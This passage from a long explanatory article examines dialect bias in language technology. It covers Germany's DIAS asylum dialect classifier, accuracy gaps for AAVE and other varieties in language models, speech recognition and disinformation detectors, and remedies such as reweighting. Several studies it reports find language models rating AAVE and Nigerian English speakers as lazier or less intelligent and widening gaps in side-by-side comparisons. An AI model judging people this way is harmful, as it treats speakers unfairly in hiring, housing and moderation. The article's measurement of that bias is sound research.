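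|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Not truthful | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 people the software contradicts, 135 (61 percent) are telling the truth. An official who takes "85 percent accurate" to mean that a contradicted person is 85 percent likely to be lying would be badly mistaken. On these numbers, reports that support a person's account are much more reliable, since they are right for 765 of 780 people, or 98 percent.

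The result depends heavily on how many applicants tell the truth. If *t* is the share who do, *e* the share of truthful people wrongly contradicted and *s* the share of false accounts caught, then

truthful share of those contradicted = *et* / [*et* + *s*(1 − *t*)]

With *e* at 15 percent and *s* at 85 percent, this gives:

| Truthful applicants per 1,000 | Truthful people contradicted | Others contradicted | Truthful share of those contradicted |
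|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 147 | 17 | 90% |
| 900 | 135 | 85 | 61% |
| 800 | 120 | 170 | 41% |
| 600 | 90 | 340 | 21% |

The problem is worse for speakers of dialects that DIAS recognizes less accurately. If it recognizes a dialect only 70 percent of the time, its results wrongly contradict the claims of 30 percent of that dialect's truthful speakers, twice the share in the example. If 900 of 1,000 applicants are truthful, that is 270 people. If DIAS still correctly contradicts 85 of the 100 untruthful applicants, 76 percent of the applicants it contradicts are telling the truth.

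The example is too simple because it treats every recognition error as a contradiction. An official might still accept a Syrian's account if DIAS gave Iraqi 50 percent and Levantine 45. The low figures for North Africans also show that 15 percent is too high for some groups. In the first half of 2024, reports contradicted only 9 percent of all applicants tested. A 15 percent error rate among truthful people would be possible only if a large share of applicants lied and DIAS missed nearly all of them. The real value of *e* is unknown and probably differs a great deal between nationalities.

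### "Only an indication"

BAMF defends DIAS by saying that no one loses an asylum case because of a DIAS report alone. The government says the results have "no evidential character" (*keinen Beweischarakter*). Internal instructions require officials to weigh a report together with everything else they know, and to let the applicant explain any contradiction during the interview. A linguist's report carries more weight, and BAMF can order one in exceptional cases if doubts remain. Applicants without documents may benefit when DIAS supports their account.

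Critics reply that an indication can still influence a case. The official receives the report before the interview, so Manzotti argues that it shapes the questions and may prejudice the interviewer. Beck adds that when applicants have no documents, their speech and account are often the only evidence of origin. Officials may also trust the software too much, a tendency known as automation bias. BAMF could not tell Beck precisely how much weight a report carries, and Beck found that its staff are not properly trained in how DIAS works or where it fails.

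The safeguards also have gaps. According to the Bundesregierung's 2017 answer, a contradiction does not automatically lead to an expert analysis. In 2023 the government said that it did not count how many of these analyses BAMF ordered, and in 2017 it had not recorded how many people lost their cases after a contradiction. AlgorithmWatch reports that DIAS has strongly influenced some asylum cases but does not describe any of them. The harm that critics fear is plausible, but the records that could confirm or rule it out do not seem to exist.

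BAMF has also kept technical details secret. In 2022 it refused to release its data protection assessment, arguing that applicants who knew exactly how DIAS worked could practice the sounds and grammar of a favorable country of origin. That is a reason to withhold the inner workings of the models, but a weak reason to withhold recognition rates for each dialect, which would not help applicants imitate one.

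Manzotti objects that refugee claims are assessed against an applicant's nationality, or for stateless people the country where they used to live, whereas speech shows at most where someone grew up or spent a long time. Even a classifier that identified every dialect perfectly would give the wrong answer for a Syrian citizen raised in Iraq.

### The position under EU law

German law explicitly allows BAMF to record applicants' speech to determine their country or region of origin, if it tells them beforehand. No court case about DIAS was pending in June 2026. The closest precedent is a February 2023 ruling by Germany's Federal Administrative Court that BAMF could not lawfully read data from applicants' phones when less intrusive means were available. Parliament rewrote the rules a year later.

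Beck sees three possible conflicts with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 8 requires personal data to be processed fairly, and it is doubtful that DIAS does this if its training data are out of date. BAMF last properly checked the data in 2023. Article 21 forbids discrimination, and DIAS probably makes more mistakes with people from border regions and speakers of minority dialects. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy. Applicants can dispute a report in the interview, but the report is hard to challenge in court because they can't find out how DIAS classified their speech or how much the result affected the decision.

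The EU's AI Act classifies systems that help authorities examine asylum applications, including by assessing evidence, as high-risk. It exempts some systems that only prepare an assessment, unless they profile people. BAMF says that DIAS provides only an indication, and it could use this claim to argue for the exemption. A dispute over the report's weight could therefore also decide which rules apply. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The campaign group European Digital Rights wants a ban on this kind of technology.

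More countries may soon use dialect classifiers on asylum seekers. In 2023, the EU's asylum agency announced plans for a ten-year project to run a shared language-assessment platform, with an AI tool making the first check and human analysts the second. Manzotti expects the tool to resemble DIAS and to play a part in the screening that the EU's new migration rules require from June 2026. Border authorities must finish screening within seven days, and the result helps determine whether someone enters a faster procedure with fewer safeguards. Applicants can have their disagreement noted on the form, but this does not change the outcome. A wrong label could therefore affect which procedure an applicant gets before they have an interview where they could explain their accent.

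## Do other language tools fail the same speakers?

Most people never take a dialect test like BAMF's, but many dictate messages, ask chatbots for help and post on sites that filter content automatically. These tools may make more errors on some varieties, for example by transcribing them wrongly. They may also produce harsher assessments of a speaker than of someone who says the same thing in another variety.

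### Language identification

A language identifier that filters training text may mistake non-standard English for another language and reject it. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) found that identifiers rejected tweets as non-English more often when the language resembled that of Black neighborhoods than when it resembled that of white ones. The variety rejected more often is African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which many Black Americans speak. A year later, Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky responded with *Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification*, which describes an identifier trained on more varied text.

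Suppose 10 percent of a country's English posts are in a dialect, and a language identifier used to filter training data rejects 30 percent of those posts but only 5 percent of the others. The dialect's share of the remaining text falls from 10 to 7.6 percent. The rejected posts are probably the ones that differ most from standard English, so a model trained on the rest will also learn a version of the dialect closer to standard English.

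Current language models no longer treat AAVE like a foreign language. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared AAVE tweets with versions that people had rewritten in Standard American English, using EmbeddingGemma, a Google model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The pairs had an average similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical. Translations of the standard versions into six other languages scored between 0.53 and 0.87, and unrelated texts scored 0.41. This doesn't show that the filters have improved, because many of them are much simpler programs.

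### Lower accuracy on the same questions

A model can recognize that two texts mean the same thing and still answer one of them less well. Yang tested eight models on a revised version of ReDial, a set of 1,200 questions about algorithms, logic, mathematics and planning, each written in both Standard American English and AAVE. The table shows the models' results when they reasoned step by step before answering.

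| Model | Correct, standard English | Correct, AAVE | Gap in points | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 | 34% |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 8% |
| Llama 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 17% |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 5% |
| Gemma 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 | 12% |
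| Llama 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 13% |

Every model did worse on the AAVE questions, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Even small gaps make up a large share of the most accurate models' errors. GPT-5.5 got 8.9 percent of the standard questions wrong and 12.0 percent of the AAVE ones, so someone writing in AAVE would get about a third more wrong answers.

### Where the gap arises

Yang then looked for signs of the gap at each stage of building a model, starting with the tokenizer. Tokenizers split AAVE text into slightly more pieces than standard text, so Yang had nine smaller models read every question one character at a time, which removes that difference. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. So the way a tokenizer splits words during use doesn't explain the gap, although it may still have affected what the model learned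 in training.

Yang next measured how well nine models predicted the questions after pretraining alone. On a logarithmic scale, their prediction error averaged 0.56 higher on AAVE, which corresponds to a perplexity about 1.75 times as high.

Yang also compared gradients, the small changes that training on a text would make to a model's weights. Two texts that teach a model the same thing should have similar gradients. The standard and AAVE versions of a question had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated questions in standard English. Randomly deleting 15 percent of a standard question's characters had about the same effect as the change of dialect, lowering its similarity to the original to 0.36.

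Yang interprets this as a sign that dialect text is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text. A simpler reading is that these gradients reflect wording more than meaning, because models are trained to predict the exact next token, and unrelated questions in standard English share spelling, grammar and layout. Even so, the result shows that AAVE forms are unfamiliar enough to pull a model's weights in a different direction.

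In post-training, developers often use reward models to score a model's answers, and these scores steer what the model learns. Yang gave ten reward models the same questions and answers in standard English and AAVE. Eight scored the two versions significantly differently, but they did not consistently score AAVE lower. On average, they scored standard English higher on algorithm questions and AAVE higher on logic and planning, and all the differences were small. Reward models this inconsistent are unlikely to correct a gap left over from pretraining.

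AAVE lowered the finished models' accuracy by 3.09 points on average, while random typos, odd capitalization and translation lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage. The experiments found differences between the varieties at every stage, but Yang did not train any models, so the experiments can't establish which of these differences lowers the accuracy.

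### Filters for harmful content

Errors in automatic filters are another risk because they can hide what someone posts or leave a false story in place. In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) tested 16 programs that classify claims and news stories as real or fake. They used Multi-VALUE, a set of 189 grammar rules, to convert nine collections of Standard American English texts into 50 dialects of English. The rules come from a linguistic atlas that records how common each feature is in each dialect. One rule turns "will join forces" into "finna join forces", and another turns "the worst place" into "that most worst place". The resulting collection has 194,960 texts.

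When the ten detectors that learn from labeled examples were trained only on standard English, most lost 1.4 to 3.6 points of F-score (out of 100) on dialect versions of human-written texts. Scores on dialect versions of AI-written texts rose by 0.4 to 1.9 points. Lucas and colleagues suggest that detectors identify human writing by its style, which the dialect rules alter, but identify AI writing by traces that survive the conversion.

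The other six detectors were language models that received instructions but no training on the task, and they lost much more.

| Detector | F-score on human-written dialect texts | Change from standard English |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, trained on the task | 96.6 | −1.5 |
| dEFEND, trained on the task | 93.9 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3 | −11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.2 | −20.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 48.4 | −27.4 |

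The figures for the language models are less reliable. Lucas and colleagues also report that Mistral-7B missed 99.3 percent of the dialect disinformation, yet they give it a macro-averaged F-score of 78.3. A detector that misses nearly all the fake stories can't score above about 51. Some of the language models gave no usable answer for as many as 98 percent of the texts, and different ways of counting these cases might explain the conflict. All six models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

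Disinformation detectors can harm speakers through false alarms, which treat truthful posts as disinformation, or misses, which leave readers exposed to false ones. Lucas and colleagues counted 27,020 false alarms and 4,169 misses among the 31,189 errors that appeared only after the conversion to dialect. Tweets made up a third of the test data but 72 percent of the false alarms. In 81 percent of the false alarms, the detector gave its wrong answer a probability above 95 percent, so sending only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not catch most of them.

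The balance between missed disinformation and false alarms depended on the training data. Detectors trained on standard English missed more human-written disinformation in 33 of the 50 dialects. After training on dialect texts, they produced more false alarms in 43 of the 50. An average score would not show that the harm had shifted from readers, who see the missed disinformation, to writers, whose texts are wrongly flagged.

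In a test where each detector learned from one dialect and classified texts in the other 49, scores differed little between the dialects being classified. Texts in Scottish English were the easiest to classify, with an average F-score of 85.3, and texts in Maltese English were the hardest, with 80.0. Australian Vernacular English and the English of southeast England each scored 80.1. The training dialect mattered more. Detectors trained on Ghanaian English averaged 92.5, while those trained on Scottish English averaged 74.2.

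All of these results come from text that no dialect speaker wrote. According to Lucas and colleagues, no collection of disinformation written by dialect speakers exists, and native speakers judged more than 95 percent of Multi-VALUE's conversions acceptable. They consider their results a lower limit, since real dialect also differs in vocabulary and style. But Multi-VALUE's rules can produce sentences that nobody would write, such as one containing "Our democracys are", and these may confuse a detector more than real dialect would. On their own check of whether the features in a text belong to its dialect, human-written texts averaged only 0.20 out of 1 and AI-written texts 0.10. The study is better evidence that detectors react to unfamiliar grammar than that they fail Maltese speakers in particular.

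### Speech recognition and word error rate

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate. They align a program's transcript with a human one and count the words that it replaced (*S*), left out (*D*) and added (*I*). With *N* words in the human transcript,

word error rate = 100 × (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

If someone in Newcastle says "me wife likes her bike" and the program writes "my wife lakes her back", three of the five words are wrong, so the word error rate is 60 percent. Writing "my" for "me" counts as much as writing "lakes" for "likes", although only the second changes the meaning. The rate can exceed 100 percent if a program adds many words.

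Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). The error rate was almost twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. It was also higher for Black speakers when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that the gap comes from pronunciation rather than vocabulary. In Britain, Markl (2022) found higher error rates for speakers from Scotland and the north of England than for those from the south.

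Serditova and Tang (2026), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, looked for the features that cause such errors in a collection of unscripted speech by people from the Newcastle area. They compared four programs on a sample and chose the best performer, the commercial system Rev AI. Its average word error rate on the full collection was still about 32 percent.

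They then listened to recordings of 83 speakers and classified 3,005 errors they could trace to dialect, leaving out those caused by noise or by people talking over each other. Pronunciation accounted for 61 percent and local vocabulary for 20 percent. In another 10 percent, the program replaced a local form with a standard one, such as "telly" with "television", and about 8 percent involved grammar.

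Many of the pronunciation errors came from a few vowels. The vowel in words like "price" has several local forms in Newcastle, and the program transcribed "like" as "lake", "bikes" as "backs" and "clientele" as "clean tell". It also repeatedly transcribed "baths" as "bus". About 23 percent of the pronunciation errors involved a glottal stop, the catch in the throat that many British speakers use for the "t" in "butter".

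The differences between groups of Newcastle speakers are less certain. Men accounted for 57 percent of the errors, but the overall gender difference was not statistically significant. Men had significantly more errors than women only in vocabulary. Speakers aged 16 to 20 accounted for 26 percent of errors and those over 60 for 31 percent, against 18 percent for those aged 21 to 40. These are shares of errors rather than error rates per word, so a group that talked more would have a larger share. The study also has no speakers from elsewhere, so it is better at explaining the errors than at measuring a gap in accuracy between Newcastle speakers and others.

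Lai and colleagues (2025) did similar work on Appalachian English, a stigmatized dialect of the eastern United States. According to Serditova and Tang, Lai's team found recurring errors where speakers merge vowels, drop the last consonant in a cluster or use non-standard verb agreement. The team's program used a design from before neural networks became standard in speech recognition, so newer systems may make fewer of these errors.

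### Transcription scores across Italy

The accuracy of speech recognition, like that of dialect classification, can vary from town to town. Shim and Plank (2024), in *Dialetto, ma Quanto Dialetto?*, measured this at 223 places in Italy, using recordings of the same 15 sentences spoken in each local dialect. They then prompted Whisper to transcribe the recordings into standard Italian.

Many Italian dialects differ so much from standard Italian that the two can't be matched word for word, which makes word error rate unsuitable. Shim and Plank instead used chrF, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short strings of characters a transcript shares with correct ones. They had a language model write ten additional standard Italian versions of each sentence so that a valid paraphrase would not count as an error.

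| Dialect group | Places | Median chrF | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuscan | 8 | 62.3 | 57.7–64.2 |
| Umbrian | 13 | 54.8 | 49.7–60.8 |
| Venetian | 31 | 41.8 | 37.9–46.5 |
| Sicilian | 12 | 41.3 | 38.2–43.8 |
| Piedmontese | 13 | 26.4 | 25.2–28.7 |
| Lombard | 23 | 25.8 | 23.5–30.2 |
| Sardinian | 14 | 23.7 | 22.4–25.1 |
| All places | 223 | 35.5 | 27.5–42.5 |

Standard Italian developed from Tuscan, and Whisper did best in Tuscany and neighboring Umbria. Shim and Plank tested whether closeness to the standard explains this pattern by comparing recordings of 20 words from each place with those from the place that scored highest. Scores fell as the difference in sound grew, with a correlation of −0.50, so distance from the best-scoring dialect accounts for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Some of the rest is probably noise, because each place had only 15 sentences.

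Location also helped predict accuracy. When Shim and Plank held back the scores for some places and assumed each matched its nearest neighbor's, the typical error was 9.1 points. Combining several nearby scores with the dialect's distance from the best-scoring dialect reduced the error to 5.7 points.

Some of the lowest scores are for varieties that many linguists consider separate languages, such as Sardinian. For these varieties, the task is closer to translation than transcription. Sicily's scores may be too high because some of its recordings contain a lot of standard Italian.

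### What errors cost the speakers

Error rates do not measure how speakers experience these failures. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 people in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson who speak underrepresented dialects and regularly use voice technology. Most said the technology ignores their cultural background and that they constantly have to adjust to make it work. They repeated themselves, pronounced words with exaggerated care or switched to a more standard variety. Many knew the systems were not designed for them but still felt the failures were their own fault.

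These figures may overstate how common such experiences are, because the researchers recruited volunteers from the communities they expected to be affected. But people who had given up on voice technology could not take part.

A speech tool can transcribe two groups equally well and still misjudge one of them more often. The UK pilot study *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) tested programs that transcribe people's speech and then look for signs of cognitive decline. Word error rates did not differ significantly between people who spoke only English and people who also spoke other languages, but the programs wrongly flagged 28 to 37 percent of the multilingual speakers, compared with 12 to 16 percent of the others. They also tended to rate people with a South Yorkshire accent as having more severe decline than they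 had.

### The matched-guise method

Linguists use the matched-guise method to test whether listeners judge people by their speech. They play recordings of the same message in different dialects or languages and ask what each speaker is like. In the classic version, one person makes all the recordings, so listeners unknowingly rate the same speaker more than once. If they rate the speaker as less intelligent in one recording, the difference must come from the way of speaking.

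Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King (2024) adapted it to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave models a text in AAVE or standard English as part of a sentence such as "A person who says [text] is" and measured how likely the model was to continue with each of a list of traits. For a given trait,

association with AAVE = average over text pairs of ln[*P*(trait | AAVE text) / *P*(trait | standard text)]

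A positive value means the model links the trait more strongly to AAVE. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 3 percent after an AAVE text and 2 percent after its standard version, that pair contributes ln 1.5, or 0.41. The prompt never mentions race or dialect, so researchers call a difference between the varieties covert bias. They call bias overt when it appears in response to a prompt that names the group.

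Hofmann and colleagues found that language models linked AAVE more strongly than Standard American English to negative traits such as "dirty" and "lazy". The bias also affected the models' predictions about employment and crime. Using larger models or training on human feedback did not remove the bias, and sometimes made it worse. The researchers tested both unrelated texts in the two varieties and pairs of texts with the same meaning, and only the pairs separate the effect of dialect from that of topic.

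### Judging two people side by side

Employers and moderators often compare people with each other instead of judging them one at a time. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested whether such comparison changes how language models rate dialect. They used 2,019 AAVE tweets, each with a standard version written by a crowdworker. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, in six opposing pairs such as intelligence and stupidity. The models saw each tweet either alone or together with its other version.

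For each trait, the researchers reported an effect size, Cohen's *d*:

*d* = average difference between the two ratings / standard deviation of the differences

When the models were given one tweet at a time, all three rated the standard versions higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. The differences were mostly small or moderate. They were largest for traits related to language (*d* was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation) and close to zero for determination. If the differences followed a normal curve, a *d* of 0.6 would mean the standard version got the higher rating in about 73 percent of pairs.

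Showing both versions together generally widened the gaps. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52 percent on average and were large for every trait except determination. GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B also showed wider gaps on most traits. Other Llama models had gaps in the same direction, but these widened less.

When the models saw tweets side by side, Kondapally and colleagues found larger gaps in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini if the prompt said which tweet was in AAVE. This was surprising because developers train models to avoid openly racist statements, and Hofmann and colleagues had found less bias when the prompt was explicit. When the models saw one tweet at a time, naming the dialect did not consistently increase the bias.

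Some of the difference may come from the rewriting rather than the dialect. Crowdworkers asked to rewrite tweets in standard English may also have made them more formal, and a more formal text could reasonably get a higher rating for sophistication. The models also rated the tweets, not their authors. This explanation works less well for traits such as laziness, which a change of grammar or formality should not affect.

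### Housing and varieties of Nigerian English

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models* (AIES 2026), Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji extended the method beyond the United States. They gave ten open-weight models the same sentences in Standard American English, AAVE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, then measured how strongly each model linked the speaker to words such as "reliable" and "irresponsible".

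The models judged the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate, so the researchers could test whether bias changes as the relationship becomes closer. Abdullah told Smith (2026) in an interview, in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that the team chose housing because of earlier experiments in which researchers telephoned American landlords. Callers who sounded Black were offered fewer viewings and given less information, often before anyone asked about their income.

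Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports a study which found that language models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Abdullah and Orji measured the probabilities that models give to words, and Abdullah argues that because the bias appears in these probabilities, ordinary tests of a model's answers will miss it. But a small shift in the probabilities may never change an answer, so measuring them shows an association but not how many housing applicants would be turned down because of it.

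The bias also appears in German. Bui and colleagues, cited by Kondapally and colleagues, found that language models associate speakers of some German dialects with more negative traits than speakers of Standard German.

### Accents in spoken conversation

Some newer models take speech directly, so their answers can change with a speaker's accent even when the words are identical. *VIBE* (2026) measures how much the speaker's voice changes such models' open-ended answers. On recordings of 24 people with various first languages, the accent effect was largest when models gave advice (average score 8.25) and smallest when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). Models with larger accent effects on one set of recordings also tended to have larger effects on another (rank correlation 0.76).

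*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found weaker effects on the quality of replies. A language model judged replies to the same request spoken in six accents. It most often rated the reply to the Eastern European accent worst, in 52 of 238 comparisons, followed by the Chinese accent with 45. Chance would give each accent about 40. For all the models combined, the differences were not statistically significant, and 88 percent of respectfulness comparisons were ties. One model, LFM2-Audio, showed a wider spread and gave its most helpful replies to speakers with a Southern British accent.

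These results are consistent with each other if accents change what a model advises more than how politely or competently it replies. Neither experiment is direct evidence about regional dialects, because several of the accents come from speaking English as a second language.

### Do the two lists match?

Only a few varieties appear both in the studies of dialect classifiers and in the studies of other tools.

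| Variety | Dialect classifiers | Other language tools |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish English | Often confused with other British and Irish varieties, 32% recall | More speech recognition errors than for southern England |
| Australian English | F-score of 0.83 on tweets, below average | Among the hardest for disinformation detectors, by a small margin |
| Canadian English | F-score of 0.81 on tweets, the lowest | Language models predict it well |
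| Nigerian English | F-score of 0.94 on tweets | Speech recognition error rates above 20% |
| Indian English | F-score of 0.97 on tweets | More wrong answers than for standard American English |
| AAVE | No label of its own in classifiers that predict countries | Less accurate answers, more speech recognition errors, worse ratings |

As in the perplexity comparison, Canadian English is hard to classify but easy for a model to predict because it is close to American English. The more distant Nigerian and Indian varieties are easier to classify but harder for other tools to handle. Whisper also scores lower on Italian dialects the further they are from Tuscan.

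A variety's distance from standard English does not fully explain how badly language tools handle it. Disinformation detectors did as badly on the English of southeast England as on Australian English, and worse than on Scottish English, although southeast England is the home of standard British English. Dialect classifiers and speech recognition both work poorly for Scottish speakers. Too little training data could explain both failures.

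Accurate dialect recognition is part of the problem of biased judgement, because a model that could not tell AAVE from standard English would have no basis for rating the two differently. Yang trained a simple classifier on the internal states of nine language models, and it identified which of the two varieties a question was in at least 99 percent of the time. These models therefore judge most harshly the speakers of a dialect they recognize almost perfectly.

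Because classifiers that predict countries count AAVE as American English, their results cannot show whether they fail AAVE writers more often than other Americans. The correct answer is "United States" for both a Black writer in Atlanta and a white writer in Seattle, so a classifier could make most of its American errors on AAVE writers without this appearing in any of Dunn's results by country. None of the studies described here ran a dialect classifier and another language tool on the same people, which would be the most direct way to find out whether the two fail the same speakers.

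## What can make accuracy more even?

Developers can try to even out a classifier's accuracy when they collect the data, train the model or decide which of its answers to use. Lin and colleagues group remedies for speech technology similarly, but add a stage for the features a model uses. Each remedy suits some causes better than others. More text from Northland helps if the classifier was trained on too little of it, but not if people in Northland and Queensland write the same sentences.

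### Collecting more from thinly covered places

Developers can set quotas in advance for how many tweets or recordings to collect from each place. Without quotas, most will come from large, well-connected places. Suppose a country has a city of 900,000 people and a district of 100,000, and a developer can collect 10,000 samples. A quota based on population takes 9,000 from the city and 1,000 from the district, while an equal quota takes 5,000 from each. The equal quota gives the model five times as many samples from the district, but fewer from the city.

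Data can be very uneven even when the collectors choose the dialects. ADI-17, a collection of 3,033 hours of Arabic speech for training dialect classifiers, has 31 times as much Iraqi as Jordanian speech. Iraqi, Egyptian and Mauritanian make up more than half of it, and it has no Tunisian or Bahraini. *ADI-20* (2025) describes a successor that adds those two dialects. It also describes smaller versions of both collections, based on a threshold of 53 hours per dialect. Capping the hours this way makes the shares more equal without new recordings, but it discards speech from the dialects with the most data and adds none to those with the least.

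Balancing the training data may also achieve little. In the geolocation experiment by Johnson and colleagues, matching the rural share of training tweets to the rural share of the population barely changed the text model's rural accuracy.

A classifier can help find more training data. Kim, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition*, used an English accent classifier to pick out Indian-accented clips from a large collection of YouTube speech. After extra training on those clips, a speech recognition program had a word error rate of 13.7 percent for Indian speakers, compared with 15.2 percent after training on randomly chosen clips. But this method finds only speakers whose accents the classifier already recognizes. When Kim and colleagues left Indian accents out of the classifier's training and grouped clips by similarity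 instead, the error rate was 14.4 percent, so about half of the gain remained.

### Giving weak groups more weight

Training adjusts a model's settings, θ, to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. If *L*ᵍ(θ) is the average loss in group *g*, and the group supplies *n*ᵍ of the *n* training samples, ordinary training looks for the settings that

minimize Σᵍ (*n*ᵍ / *n*) × *L*ᵍ(θ)

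A group with 1 percent of the samples therefore has 1 percent of the influence. The simplest correction is to give every group the same weight, or to sample every group equally often. Worst-group training, known as group distributionally robust optimization or group DRO, looks instead for the settings that

minimize maxᵍ *L*ᵍ(θ)

In practice the program keeps a weight *q*ᵍ for each group and repeatedly updates it:

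new *q*ᵍ = *q*ᵍ × exp(η*L*ᵍ) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

The constant η sets how fast the weights change. Suppose three varieties start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2. With η set to 1, far higher than developers would use, one update shifts the weights to 19, 29 and 52 percent.

Kim and colleagues compared these methods on eight English accents from Common Voice. The training set had 220,000 American clips and fewer than 6,000 Irish ones.

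| Training method | Average accuracy across accents | Standard deviation between accents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.4% | 17.6 points |
| Equal sampling | 73.0% | 11.1 points |
| Worst-group | 73.4% | 9.8 points |

Accuracy fell for the American and Canadian accents and rose for the others. American clips make up almost half of the test set, so accuracy over all clips may have fallen even though the average across accents rose. The difference between the last two rows is too small to show which method is better, because the test set has only 23 Scottish and 33 Irish speakers.

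All three versions started from a network that Google had already trained to transcribe YouTube speech. Without this pretraining, the average was 32.2 percent, and the classifier got every Irish and Scottish clip wrong. Pretraining therefore helped the lowest-scoring accents far more than reweighting did.

Weighting moves a classifier's boundary between two varieties but adds no information about either. Weighting the varieties equally removes the classifier's bias toward the common label, which raises recall for the rarer variety and lowers it for the common one. If the two varieties are very similar, the classifier will still often confuse them, and no other weighting can raise recall for one without lowering it for the other.

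Worst-group training can also reduce accuracy. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) applied it to programs that transcribe several languages. It raised the average error in all 14 comparisons, and in 7 it also raised the error for the worst language. This happened because the losses were not comparable across languages. Long recordings produce higher losses, so Spanish, which had many of them, got a large weight although it was among the best-transcribed languages. A group whose loss stays high whatever the model learns can end up with nearly all the weight.

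Bartelds and colleagues changed the method to compare the languages on batches of roughly equal duration and to divide each group's loss in the update by that group's current weight plus a constant, which slows the growth of weights that are already large. The revised method reduced the worst language's error in all 14 comparisons, by up to 47 percent, and reduced the average error in 13.

Nobody appears to have tried this version on dialects, where the same problem could arise for a different reason. Many Canadian samples look American, so the loss for Canada may stay high however heavily it is weighted. Worst-group training could then lower accuracy on other varieties without helping Canadians much.

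### Using the speaker's location

If a developer knows where a text comes from, the model can choose among fewer labels. Dunn and Edwards-Brown (2024), in *Geographically-Informed Language Identification*, tested this on a related task, identifying which of 916 languages a sample of about 50 characters was written in. They trained 16 regional models, each covering the languages of its region plus 31 international ones, such as English and Swahili, that might turn up anywhere. For comparison, they trained one model on all 916 languages with the same data and design.

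The regional models had higher F-scores in every region, with gains ranging from 1.7 points in Southeast Asia to 10.4 points in North Africa. Much of the gain came from the international languages. In Western Europe, for example, the F-score for English rose from 0.34 to 0.86. For local languages alone, the gain ranged from zero in South Asia to 4.9 points in North America.

Dunn and Edwards-Brown also ran both approaches on 189 million tweets from 157 countries. The two approaches gave the same label to 92 percent of tweets from Brazil but only 74 percent of those from South Asia. The tweets had no verified labels, so disagreement shows where the choice of model matters but not which model is right. Dunn and Edwards-Brown infer from the first test that the regional models are usually better, and conclude that under-represented populations are affected most.

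The regional models that produce this gain work less well for people who have moved, because they are built on the assumption that local languages stay in their region. For example, the model for East Asia has no label for Quechua, an Indigenous language of the Andes, so it cannot identify a Quechua tweet sent from Japan.

Using location as an input can make a dialect classifier's task circular. If the label is the country a tweet came from and the model receives the country as an input, the input is the answer. In an asylum case, the person's origin is the fact in dispute. Location is more useful within a country, where a model told that a writer is in New Zealand only has to choose among that country's regions. It can also improve the language filters that select texts for a dialect classifier's training data.

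### Accepting several labels

Multi-label classifiers can handle sentences that fit several dialects. To train one, developers need examples labeled with every dialect they fit, and these are expensive. Mekky and colleagues cite a cost of up to $1,700 for having speakers from nine countries judge 1,120 sentences, or about 17 cents per judgment. At that price, labeling Keleg and Magdy's 18,000 training tweets for all 18 countries would cost about $55,000.

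Mekky and colleagues generated the labels automatically instead. They first showed that the existing labels were poor. An Egyptian speaker accepted as Egyptian 51 of 60 tweets that a classifier had struggled to learn to reject. They then combined two sources of new labels. For sentences very close to standard Arabic or strongly dialectal, they used 18 yes-or-no classifiers, one per country. For those in between, they used GPT-4o, which was better at finding overlaps. They trained a model on the easier sentences first and added the more ambiguous ones in stages.

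On 1,000 test sentences, the best version had a macro-averaged F-score of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for the strongest earlier system. Part of the lead over the 2024 contest entries may come from GPT-4o's broader training data, since contestants could use only the data that Abdul-Mageed and colleagues supplied.

These averages do not show whether the new model narrowed the gap between countries such as Egypt and Syria, and the test covers only 11 of the 18 countries. In Keleg and Magdy's study, accepting valid alternatives closed only a small part of that gap. Giving several labels is also less useful to anyone who needs a single answer, although a single answer would be misleading for an ambiguous sentence.

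### Leaving some samples unanswered

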